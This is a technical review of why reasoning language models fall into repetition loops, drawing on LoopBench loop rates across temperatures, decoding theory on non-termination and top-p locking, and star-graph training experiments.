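Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. It has 100 questions of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are arithmetic: square roots digit by digit, long division, and Newton's method, which approaches a root by repeated correction. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and logic problems in which people deduce hidden numbers from each other's statements. GPT-5 generated the questions, and the model being tested gets a standing instruction to show every step.

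A response contains a numerical loop if it repeats a string of digits back to back for more than 500 tokens in total. It contains a statement loop if the same sentence or group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. The digit threshold is meant to avoid counting legitimate long decimals as loops, since no question should require more than 500 decimal places.

The sample questions cast some doubt on this. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a numerical loop for any model that writes one digit per token. Another asks for the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each move and avoiding every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such path exists, because the sum must go from 0 to 36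 in steps of 1 and therefore has to equal 3 at some point. Flaws like these may be confined to a few questions, but they make the absolute rates hard to interpret, especially for numerical loops. Comparisons of one model at several temperatures are less affected, because the questions stay the same.

Duan and colleagues ran the open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 throughout. They also raised top-k with temperature, from 5 to 15 to 30, and set top-p to 0.95 at the lowest temperature and 0.9 at the other two. The differences between the columns below are therefore mostly, but not entirely, due to temperature.

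| Model | Statement loops at T = 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Numerical loops at T = 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 45% | 4% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45% | 37% | 2% | 30% | 19% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 36% | 2% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45% | 25% | 2% | 25% | 17% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 7% | 6% | under 1% | 16% | 9% | 3% |
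| QwQ-32B | 8% | 6% | 2% | 38% | 24% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 10% | 2% | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 4% | 1% | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 18% | 9% | 4% | 45% | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% | 13% | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30% | 12% | 7% | 18% | 30% | 36% |

In every model, statement loops were less common at the highest temperature than at the lowest. In the R1-Distill-Qwen models, most of the drop came between 0.6 and 1.0. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for these models to prevent endless repetition, but at that temperature they still produced statement loops in 36% to 45% of responses. The recommended temperature evidently doesn't prevent loops on questions this prone to them.

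Raising the temperature doesn't reliably prevent numerical loops, which were more persistent than statement loops. They still occurred at T = 1.0 in every model, and in the two Phi-4 models they became roughly twice as common as the temperature rose. One possible reason is that a response stuck in a statement loop never gets far enough to enter a numerical one, so preventing statement loops leaves more responses that can.

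At T = 0.1, the three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, which have no reasoning training, produced numerical loops in about half of their responses, more than any reasoning model in the table. Under 2% of their responses at that temperature had statement loops. At T = 1.0, they produced numerical loops in between 15% and 19% of responses.

The same models looped far less on ordinary questions. Duan and colleagues also tested them on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and 200 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers many disciplines at graduate level. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's combined loop rate on SuperGPQA was 13.5% at T = 0.1, 7.5% at 0.6 and zero at 1.0. None of the four older R1 distillations looped on any AIME problem at T = 1.0.

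### Does model size matter?

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size or distillation, and infer that loops come from how these models generate text rather than from a lack of capacity. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but much of the conflict comes from pooling unrelated models.

Within the R1-Distill-Qwen family, LoopBench reproduces the finding that larger models loop less. At T = 0.1, the combined rate of both kinds of loop falls from 92% with 7 billion parameters to 76% with 14 billion and 67% with 32 billion, and it also falls with size at the other two temperatures. The rate does not fall with size in the Qwen3 family, because its larger models produce more numerical loops. A correlation between size and looping across all models mixes these trends with large differences between families.

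Those differences between families are similar in the two studies. On the AIME with greedy decoding, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. On LoopBench at T = 0.1, their statement-loop rates were 45% and 8%. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap.

Distillation alone can't explain the differences in looping either. Duan and colleagues emphasise one outlier, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Its statement-loop rate is about as low as QwQ-32B's, which weakens any claim that distilled models must loop. This result doesn't conflict with the narrower argument that distilled models loop because they learn imperfectly, since a model that learned its teacher's behaviour well would be expected to loop little.

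The remaining disagreement has several likely causes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and their solutions seldom require hundreds of digits, so the numerical loops that dominate for Qwen3 on LoopBench hardly arise there. The thresholds also differ. The penalty of 1.1 may have made the models harder to compare, since the same setting can have a stronger effect on one model than on another. It would also affect numerical loops and statement loops differently. Once a response has used all ten digits, the penalty applies to all of them and hardly discourages one relative to another, whereas in a statement loop it can still favour a word the model has not yet used.

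Both teams used the AIME, so their results give a rough idea of how much the settings matter. At T = 0.1, Duan and colleagues found loops in 17% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to the 2025 problems and 10% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. With greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found 49% and 37% for the two years combined. Some of the difference could be noise, since 17% of 30 problems is only five. Temperature could also explain some of it. T = 0.1 turns a 60 to 40 preference into 98 to 2, which is nearly greedy, but it turns a 51 to 49 preference into only 60 to 40, so close calls stay random. The penalty and the different definitions presumably account for much of the rest, so loop rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

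For four Pythia models, Farid computed the temperature at which a model already in a loop would have an even chance of leaving it within 16 rounds. The median rose from 0.43 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 for the one with 1 billion. Larger models may thus enter loops less often but need a higher temperature to leave them. Nobody has shown that this holds for reasoning models, which are mostly much larger.

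### Loops in ideas

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) counts the failed attempts at the 2025 AIME in which the model repeatedly resumed from a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. This behavior is closer to a semantic loop.

| Model | Failed attempts that loop, greedy decoding | Failed attempts that loop, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
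| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

Sampling reduced these loops and larger models had fewer of them, as with repeated text. But the reduction was much smaller than for repeated text. Under nucleus sampling, between a quarter and a half of the failed attempts still went back to a rejected idea. Randomness may do more to vary a model's wording than to make it abandon a bad approach.

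Wolf and colleagues don't report how many attempts they examined or how they recognised a return to a rejected step. They also count loops only among failed attempts, which distorts the comparison between the two decoding methods. If 60 of 100 greedy attempts fail and 50 of those loop, the share is 83%. If sampling breaks 30 of those loops and all 30 attempts then succeed, 20 of the remaining 30 failures loop, or 67%. The number of loops would fall by 60%, but the reported share would fall only from 83% to 67%.

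A very small test by Farid gave a similar result. He ran Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on the first 18 problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with thinking mode on and a budget of 1,024 tokens. At T = 0.2 it answered 5 problems correctly and ran out of tokens on the other 13. In those 13 responses, the model kept going back to the same step with small changes of wording, but never fell into an exact loop. It solved 10 problems at T = 0.4, 11 at T = 0.6, and 4 at each of T = 1.0 and T = 1.3.

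This resembles the pattern behind the developers' advice, with too much repetition at low temperatures and incoherence at high ones, but 18 problems are too few to establish it. The difference between 5 and 11 correct answers has a p-value of 0.09, so it could reasonably be due to chance. The token budget was also short. With 30,000 tokens, some of the 13 responses might have reached an answer, and others might have started repeating the same words. Still, counting repeated phrases would have produced a loop rate of zero for this model at a temperature where repetition kept it from solving most of the problems.

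### Commercial models and newer releases

Duan and colleagues also tested six models through their companies' online services, with the default decoding settings. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 looped on between 12% and 16%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on 23%. Nearly all of these were numerical loops. Statement loops stayed below 1.5% in every model except MiMo-V2-Flash, where the rate was 4.9%. On the AIME, the only loop with thinking on was in one response from DeepSeek-Reasoner.

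These rates are lower than those of most open models at T = 0.6, but they don't measure how the commercial models would behave at a low temperature. The defaults may differ between companies, and providers might also use hidden software to stop repetitive responses. Thinking made little difference to the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro looped slightly more with thinking off, at 7.4%.

All the reasoning models in these measurements date from 2025. Developers have since moved towards recommending a temperature of 1.0, and the rates above don't show whether their newer models loop more or less than the older ones at low temperatures. Qwen3.6 would be a good model to test next, because its weights are public and Qwen recommends different temperatures for different tasks. Running it on the same AIME problems at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1.0, with no penalty and fixed cut-offs, would make the results comparable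 with those for QwQ-32B.

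## Why deterministic decoding can fail to stop

Greedy decoding can continue a response forever even when the model always assigns some probability to ending it. The simplest explanation treats the model as a machine with a finite number of states, but it is exact only for models with a short memory.

### The finite-state argument

Suppose a model's only input is the last word, and it always outputs the most probable next one. If "I" leads to "think", "think" to "that" and "that" to "I", the model will repeat "I think that" forever, because its input is the same every time it reaches "I".

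The same holds for any fixed window of text. If the next token depends only on the last K tokens and the software chooses it deterministically, a given window always leads to the same next token, and so to the same next window. Once a window recurs, everything since its first appearance repeats forever. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only V^K windows, so a response that never ends must eventually repeat one.

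The argument doesn't hold under random sampling, because the same window can then lead to different tokens. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. The state is the text in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. They prove that this process eventually settles into long-run frequencies that don't depend on the prompt, but this can take a very long time at a low temperature. Their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, settled after 300 steps at T = 1 but had not settled after a million at T = 0.2.

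A real model has too many possible windows for this argument to matter in practice. Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10^9632 possible transitions between windows for GPT-3. A reasoning model's response also usually fits inside the context window, so no token drops out. When the model writes a sentence for the hundredth time, its input includes the 99 earlier copies. As Farid points out, the full state therefore never recurs, and the model could in principle stop repeating after any copy.

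A real greedy loop continues as long as, at every position in the loop, the token that continues it is more probable than any other token. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) states this weaker condition precisely. The condition can fail, as it did when OpenThinker3-1.5B left its semantic loop in the letter-pair problem under greedy decoding. But exact loops usually strengthen with repetition, so the condition tends to keep holding. In Farid's tests, greedy decoding led GPT-2 into a loop within 320 tokens on 37 of 40 prompts.

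The argument also assumes perfectly deterministic decoding, but greedy decoding on real hardware isn't perfectly deterministic, as QwQ-32B's differing continuations showed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces such differences to rounding errors, which can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs differed across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, though 32-bit arithmetic almost removed the variation. Rounding errors probably won't get a model out of an established loop, where the next token is much more probable than the alternatives. They are more likely to affect whether the model enters the loop.

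### Repetition in a one-word Markov model

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, tried to calculate how prone a model is to repetition if it looks only at the previous word. Let B be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end token, and let s be the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure of repetition is:

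```
R = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, ... of trace(B^(2k)) / s^k
```

The trace adds up each word's probability of returning to itself after 2k steps. This sum is an upper bound on the probability of going around a k-step loop twice. Dividing by s^k averages over the possible paths. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so s is 1 and dividing by s^k no longer shrinks the terms. If the table contains a loop, the sum over k is infinite.

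This result agrees with the finite-state argument, but the rest of the theory is less well supported. Fu and colleagues extend it to real language models by assuming that each step adds small, independent random deviations to the table. In a real loop, the deviations aren't independent, because each repetition tends to push the probabilities in the same direction. Their theorem for the extension also requires s to be greater than 4, so it doesn't cover greedy decoding.

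One explanation for repetition is that it comes from "high inflow" words, which are likely to follow many different words. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) tested this by finding the tokens on which models' next-token predictions settle. These included high-inflow tokens in 12 of 13 models, but the pattern reflected how common the tokens were. The paper also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who merged high-inflow word pairs into single tokens. Merging only the pairs that were repetitive in the training data worked as well as merging all of them, while merging a random selection of the same size did not.

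### How a decoding rule can exclude the end token

A response can also run forever without looping if the decoding rule never allows the end token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as consistent if it gives infinitely long responses a total probability of 0, so text sampled from its unmodified probabilities ends with probability 1.

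Most neural language models should meet this condition. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, and normalisation inside the network keeps the logits within fixed limits, so the end token's probability always stays above some positive number x. The chance that a response is still running after t tokens is at most (1 − x)^t, which shrinks towards 0, so the response ends with probability 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that many popular families of language models have this property, called tightness. But tightness guarantees only that the response ends eventually. If x is one in a billion, the bound is almost useless for a limit of 30,000 tokens, because it is still about 99.997% at that point.

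Welleck and colleagues call a decoding rule incomplete if it excludes at least one token at every step. They prove that there is a consistent model from which any incomplete rule produces an endless response with probability 1. Greedy decoding and top-k sampling exclude at least one token at every step, and top-p sampling nearly always does.

The proof uses a small network whose internal state is always positive. Its output weights are positive for ordinary tokens and negative for the end token, so the end token always has the lowest logit. Even a rule that drops only the least probable token will therefore drop the end token every time. Because the logits are bounded, unmodified sampling would still choose the end token eventually.

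The same result occurs in a model with only three tokens that always assigns a probability of 0.6 to token A, 0.3 to token B and 0.1 to the end token.

| Decoding rule | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 10 |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 46 |
| Sampling at T = 0.2 | About 8,000 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | Never ends |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | Never ends |
| Greedy decoding | Never ends |

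The theorem doesn't apply to sampling with temperature alone, because the end token keeps a nonzero probability at any temperature above 0. But a low temperature can delay the end token so long that the response reaches its token limit first.

This example also shows that token-level and sequence-level sharpening differ. The most probable complete response is the empty one, with a probability of 0.1, while the endless string of As that greedy decoding produces has a probability of 0. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses would therefore favour very short responses in this model.

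The theorem proves only that there is a model for which decoding never stops. A well-trained model normally ranks the end token first when its answer is complete. To measure how often decoding fails to stop in practice, Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on Wikipedia paragraphs and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, about 12% of continuations from the simpler network and 1.5% from the other reached that limit. With GPT-2, 38% of greedy continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens.

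Choosing randomly between the two most probable tokens cut the rate to 0.01% in both recurrent networks. That rule still excludes almost the whole vocabulary, so in theory it is about as vulnerable as greedy decoding. The difference suggests that excluding the end token was only part of the problem. A little randomness was usually enough for the text to reach a point where the end token ranked in the top two.

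Their first remedy is to keep the end token available at every step under top-k or top-p. The response must then end eventually, though it may still repeat itself first. The second is a self-terminating model, in which the end token's probability rises at every step:

```
probability of ending at step t ≥ 1 − (1 − e)^(t+1)
```

Here e is a small number that the developer chooses. Once the end token's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding must pick it. With e = 0.001, this happens within about 700 tokens, whatever the model is writing about. The GPT-2 version always stopped within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) changes the design to let the probability of ending fall as well as rise during generation. For a reasoning model, the original remedy would act much like a token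 budget, since it guarantees that the response stops but not that the model has solved the problem.

### How long it takes to leave a loop

Once a model is in a loop, the temperature determines how soon it is likely to leave. Suppose, for illustration, that the loop is 30 tokens long and that at each position the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the token that continues the loop and 0.01 to a single alternative that leaves it. At T = 1, the chance of completing another cycle is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the model takes about 4 cycles on average to leave.

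When the continuing token has only one alternative, temperature raises the odds of staying in the loop to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, odds of 99 to 1 become 9,801 to 1, and leaving takes about 330 cycles. If repetition has made the model more confident, so that it gives the continuing token a probability of 0.9999, the odds are already 9,999 to 1 at T = 1, and leaving takes about as long.

| Temperature | Average cycles to leave, staying probability 0.99 | Average cycles to leave, staying probability 0.9999 |
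|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 330 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 155,000 |
| 0.5 | 330 | 3.3 million |
| Greedy decoding | Never | Never |

A budget of 30,000 tokens allows 1,000 cycles. At T = 0.6, the model would almost certainly leave the fresh loop within those cycles but would have less than a 1% chance of leaving the entrenched one.

Raising the temperature therefore helps far more before a loop is entrenched than after. At T = 1, the model leaves the fresh loop after about 100 tokens and the entrenched one after about 10,000, a third of the token budget. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 gives a larger relative speed-up in the entrenched loop, but the delay is still long. The model would need a temperature of about 2 to leave the entrenched loop after about 100 tokens, and the rest of the text would probably be incoherent at that temperature.

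These results depend heavily on how the probability of leaving the loop is distributed. If the same 26% chance per cycle came from a single uncertain token and the other 29 were certain, leaving at T = 0.5 would take about 9 cycles instead of 330. If each token's 0.01 probability of leaving were instead split equally among 100 alternatives, leaving would take about 33,000 cycles.

### How top-p can remove the way out

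The calculation assumes that the software doesn't cut off improbable tokens. Chen and Wang call a position locked when sampling cannot leave the loop there. They prove that, with top-p set above 0.5, a position is locked exactly when the probability of the loop token is at least p. With top-p at 0.95, every position in the illustrated loop would be locked from the start, even at T = 1.

A low temperature makes locking easier if the software applies it before the top-p cut-off, as the Transformers library does by default. At T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the settings Qwen recommends for QwQ-32B, a token with an original probability of about 85% is enough to lock a position. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, applies the cut-off first by default, so a token still needs an original probability of 95%.

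To test how often whole loops lock, Chen and Wang gave 11 models contexts in which a sentence or other short passage was repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions. None locked when Chen and Wang sampled without a cut-off. Because the repetition was imposed, these percentages don't measure how often a model would enter a loop by itself.

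They also had two models write structured text, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. For each setting, they counted how many of 360 responses looped until the limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 with the developers' cut-offs | 59 | 54 |
| T = 0.6 without cut-offs | 53 | 40 |
| T = 1 without cut-offs | 24 | 0 |

Removing the cut-offs helped a little, and raising the temperature helped much more. At T = 0.6 without cut-offs, the models could always leave a loop, but the probability was often too low to make this likely within 3,000 tokens. The tests did not use mathematics problems, so the counts may not apply to long reasoning.

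### Loops as wells that deepen

Farid describes the same process in the language of dynamical systems. He compares a loop to a well that holds a particle, and temperature to the random jolts that may knock the particle out. The depth of the well is the gap D between the logit of the loop token and that of its best rival. Because the softmax makes the odds between the two tokens e^(D/T), the chance of leaving during one cycle at low temperature is approximately:

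```
chance of leaving per cycle ≈ m × e^(−D/T)
```

Here m is the number of alternatives that share the smallest gap in the loop. In the illustration, a staying probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, which is why two averages in the earlier table are both about 330.

Farid estimated the gaps of loops in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M from how the chance of leaving a loop varied with temperature. His estimates were typically within 7% of the measured gaps. This is weak support for the comparison with physics because, as he acknowledges, the formula follows almost directly from the softmax. The theory is more useful for working out what happens as the well deepens.

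If the gap grows by a fixed amount each cycle, the model may never leave, whatever the temperature. If the gap levels off, the model is certain to leave eventually, but the expected wait grows like e^(D/T) as the temperature falls. An intermediate case, in which the gap grows like g log c, where c is the cycle number and g is a constant, has a threshold temperature. The chance of leaving in cycle c then falls like c^(−g/T). The sum of these chances over all cycles is finite below T = g and infinite at or above it, so the model may stay forever below that temperature but is certain to leave at or above it.

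Logits can't grow without limit, so gaps in a real model can't either, and a levelling-off curve fitted most of the loops Farid measured best. Plain sampling therefore doesn't trap a model forever at any temperature above 0, though it may trap it for longer than the budget lasts. Once the gap has levelled off, the temperature that gives an even chance of leaving within N cycles is roughly:

```
T = D / ln(m × N / ln 2)
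```

For the entrenched loop in the illustration, with 30 ways out per cycle and 1,000 cycles, this gives a temperature of 0.86. Allowing 10,000 cycles lowers it only to 0.71, because the temperature depends on the logarithm of the number of cycles. In GPT-2's actual loops, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for a single cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

Farid also tested raising the temperature only after GPT-2 starts to loop. Starting from T = 0.3, this cut the share of responses with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the responses were still repetitive. Going back to the first token of the loop and sampling again from there, at T = 0.5, removed every exact loop, but 91% of the responses were still repetitive. Farid argues that the text already written keeps the model trapped, and changing the temperature doesn't remove that text. Neither method produced more coherent text than a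 fixed temperature of 0.8.

The theory of wells covers only exact loops. When Qwen3-0.6B reached its token limit at T = 0.2, it was rephrasing the same step, so there was no fixed next token from which to measure a gap.

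## Controlled experiments on the cause of looping

A low temperature keeps a model in a loop once the looping step is the most probable one, but that doesn't explain how this step became the most probable. Pipis and colleagues attribute it to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learns. On their account, low temperature amplifies these errors until they become loops. The large gap between OpenThinker3's loop rate and its teacher's fits this claim. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a large model's training text, so the claim can't be checked directly there. The team instead trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on an artificial task whose correct probabilities they had set themselves.

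### Why the easy step can win

Pipis and colleagues divide a chain of thought into actions, each a short run of tokens that carries out one logical step. A progress-making action brings the chain closer to the solution, while a cyclic action returns it to an earlier point, for example by restating the problem.

Suppose there are n equally common situations, and each has its own correct next step. In the training data, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the writer takes an easy step, such as starting again, which is the same in every situation. Now suppose a learner can't tell the n situations apart. Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the probabilities that fit the training data best for such a learner:

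```
easy step:                  p
each of the n hard steps:   (1 − p) / n
```

The proof is short. If the learner gives the easy step probability q_0 and the hard steps probabilities q_1 to q_n, its average training loss is:

```
loss = −p × log(q_0) − ((1 − p) / n) × (log(q_1) + ... + log(q_n))
```

For probabilities that must add up to 1, a loss of this form is smallest when each probability is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights are p for the easy step and (1 − p)/n for each hard step. These add up to 1, so the loss is smallest when each probability equals its weight.

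The learner estimates the frequency of the easy step exactly, yet the easy step still becomes the most probable choice whenever n, the number of indistinguishable hard steps, is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the writer starts again. Three hard steps are enough if the writer starts again 30% of the time, while 50 are needed if the writer does so 2% of the time. This fits the fact that instruction-tuned models, which are trained on text with fewer restarts, tend to loop less.

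Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, though the model doesn't weigh risks. The effect follows from ordinary training and would occur in any learner that fits probabilities to data and can't distinguish the hard steps.

The proposition concerns whole steps, but greedy decoding in a language model picks single tokens. Pipis and colleagues note that the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training that fits the tokens also fits the steps. But if all the hard steps begin with the same word, such as "Therefore", the probability of that word is their combined probability, 1 − p. Greedy decoding would then begin a hard step, possibly the wrong one, instead of going back. How strongly the proposition applies to a real chain of thought therefore depends on where the wording of the alternatives diverges. The problem doesn't arise in the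 artificial task, where every step is a single token.

### A graph with one hard choice

The task is a variation on the star-graph task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). A star graph has a central node, the root, from which several separate paths lead. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges and the name of a goal node at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the root to the goal.

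Only the first step away from the root is difficult. After that, each node has a single onward edge, which the model can look up in the list. The model could find the first step by tracing the path backwards from the goal, but transformers trained to predict the next token don't learn to do this. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each node, so it can get every node except the first by looking up the onward edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the shortcut leaves only one token per example to support learning to trace the path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models without showing them the correct earlier nodes, the models did learn the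 first step. The prompt therefore contains enough information, and the difficulty comes from the training method.

Pipis and colleagues added a start node with a single edge to the root and replaced the direct path in the training text with a random walk. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. This jump, or reset, represents a reasoning model's habit of starting again. The reset is easy to learn because the prompt includes the start node's name.

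With five paths, a student that can't tell them apart should follow the proposition with n = 5 and p = 0.3. At the root, it gives each of the five outgoing edges a probability of 0.14 and the reset 0.30. A perfect learner gives the correct edge 0.70 and the reset 0.30. Applying the temperature formula to both shows how often each would leave the root on a given visit, provided that its choice depends only on the current node:

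| Temperature | Student that can't tell the paths apart | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |

At T = 1, the perfect learner and the student are equally likely to move on. Lowering the temperature makes the perfect learner more reliable but makes the student more likely to loop. Under greedy decoding, the student alternates between the start and the root forever. Changing the temperature also can't help the student choose the right path, because the five edges have equal probabilities at every temperature. A student that leaves the root therefore picks the correct edge a fifth of the time.

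### Results on the hard and easy graphs

The main model had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters. Pipis and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2 million walks, then tested it on new graphs. They counted a walk as correct if it used only edges and resets the task allows, reached the goal and stopped there. Each of the five paths was four steps long in the hard graph and two steps long in the easy graph.

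The researchers later retrained the models because Taehyun Kim noticed a fault in the synthetic experiments. Training software pads short sequences with filler tokens, which a model should ignore, but the original code left them visible. The correction changed some results, including how far models overestimate the reset, but Pipis and colleagues say the main conclusions still hold. The fault did not affect their tests of pretrained reasoning models. The graph results below come from the corrected experiments.

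On the hard graph, greedy decoding reached the goal 5.48% of the time, well below the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Most of the failed walks alternated between the start and the root. Some eventually left this loop, because a transformer's probabilities depend on the whole walk so far and can shift from one visit to the next.

At T = 0.2, the model returned from the root to the start 6.16 times per walk on average. The simple calculation in the table predicts about nine, which is the right order of magnitude but somewhat too high. One likely reason is that the model's reset probability tended to fall as the walk went on.

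Accuracy at positive temperatures reached at most about 20%. By contrast, many real reasoning models do much better than chance when sampled. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to the training walks, which never went down a wrong path. They therefore trained another model on walks that explored wrong paths. At the root, these walks took the correct edge with probability 0.5, one of the four wrong edges with a combined probability of 0.2, and the reset with probability 0.3. A walk that reached the end of a wrong path went back to the start.

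When the training data included exploration, the model's accuracy was still near zero under greedy decoding but reached 72.25% at T = 1. A perfect learner is almost always correct with the same token budget. The trained model's walks averaged 67.4 nodes, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

The difference in length is about what the proposition implies. A perfect learner takes the correct edge on half of its visits to the root, whereas a student that can't tell the paths apart takes it on 14% of them. With no limit on length, these probabilities give an expected walk of about 24.5 nodes for the perfect learner and about 87 for the student. The trained model's average falls between the two, closer to the student's, and would be higher if the budget didn't cut off the longest walks. Sampling gets the model away from the root, but the model is still poor at distinguishing the right path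 from the others. The same weakness could explain why OpenThinker3's responses remained longer than its teacher's at temperatures where they hardly ever looped.

Looping almost disappeared on the easy graph. Greedy decoding produced none without exploration and very little with it, and accuracy was close to perfect at every temperature. With shorter paths, the model learned to favour the correct edge, and greedy decoding then followed it. The number of paths, the frequency of resets in the training data and the decoding rule were the same as before, so this is the best evidence in the paper that a failure to learn the hard step causes the loops.

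### Smaller models on the same graph

A step can also be hard to learn because the model is too small. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the easy graph, without exploration, and drew the node names from a larger set to make the task slightly harder.

| Model | Parameters | Average returns from root to start, greedy decoding | Average reset probability at the root |
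|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 7.1 million | 52.96 | 0.745 |
| 2 layers | 14.2 million | 10.35 | 0.472 |
| 12 layers | 85 million | 0 | 0.286 |

The two smaller models looped heavily on a task that the largest one solved almost perfectly. Unlike the models Duan and colleagues compared, all three had the same training data and settings, so size alone caused the difference. This supports the view that smaller reasoning models loop more because they learn less well.

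The last column doesn't fit the proposition. A learner that merely confuses the paths should give the reset a probability of 0.3, as in the training data, but the smaller models gave it much more. Part of the excess comes from the averaging, because walks that loop for longer contribute more visits to the root. Counting each walk equally lowers the averages to 0.532 for the one-layer model and 0.356 for the two-layer model, which are still above 0.3. Even the large model overestimated the reset's probability on the hard graph early in training, with averages of 0.372 without exploration and 0.430 with it after 1,000 of 100,000 steps.

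Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks overestimate the probability of a reset because resets are common and simple, and networks tend to learn simple patterns first. They haven't tested this thoroughly. If language models make the same error, sampling would have a harder time getting small or undertrained ones out of loops. A model that resets with probability 0.745 leaves the root on only about a quarter of its visits, even at T = 1.

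### Mistakes that persist from one attempt to the next

A model can also loop when there is no hard step to learn. In another version of the task, the training walk goes from the start to the root, takes one of the five paths at random, and follows it to the end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the start and again takes one of the five at random. At the root, the model should therefore give each path a probability of 0.2, whichever one leads to the goal.

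The trained model came close to this, but a path that was slightly too probable on one visit tended to be slightly too probable on the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. Over 4,000 test graphs, the most visited path in each greedy walk received an average of 11.84 visits. Greedy accuracy was 44.43%, about what a model would achieve if it tried just over two of the five paths before running out of tokens. At the positive temperatures tested, the most visited path received about 2.1 visits and accuracy was about 99%.

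Pipis and colleagues measured the persistence directly by comparing consecutive visits to the root under greedy decoding. The most probable choice was the same on both visits in 80.46% of cases, and the second most probable choice was the same in 60.29%. If the model's preferences changed at random between visits, each figure would be about 20%.

The second figure can't be the result of the model becoming more likely to repeat a path it has just written down, because greedy decoding never takes the second most probable path. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the preferences are part of what the model has learned. The percentages probably overstate how persistent a typical walk is, because walks that loop for longer contribute more pairs of visits.

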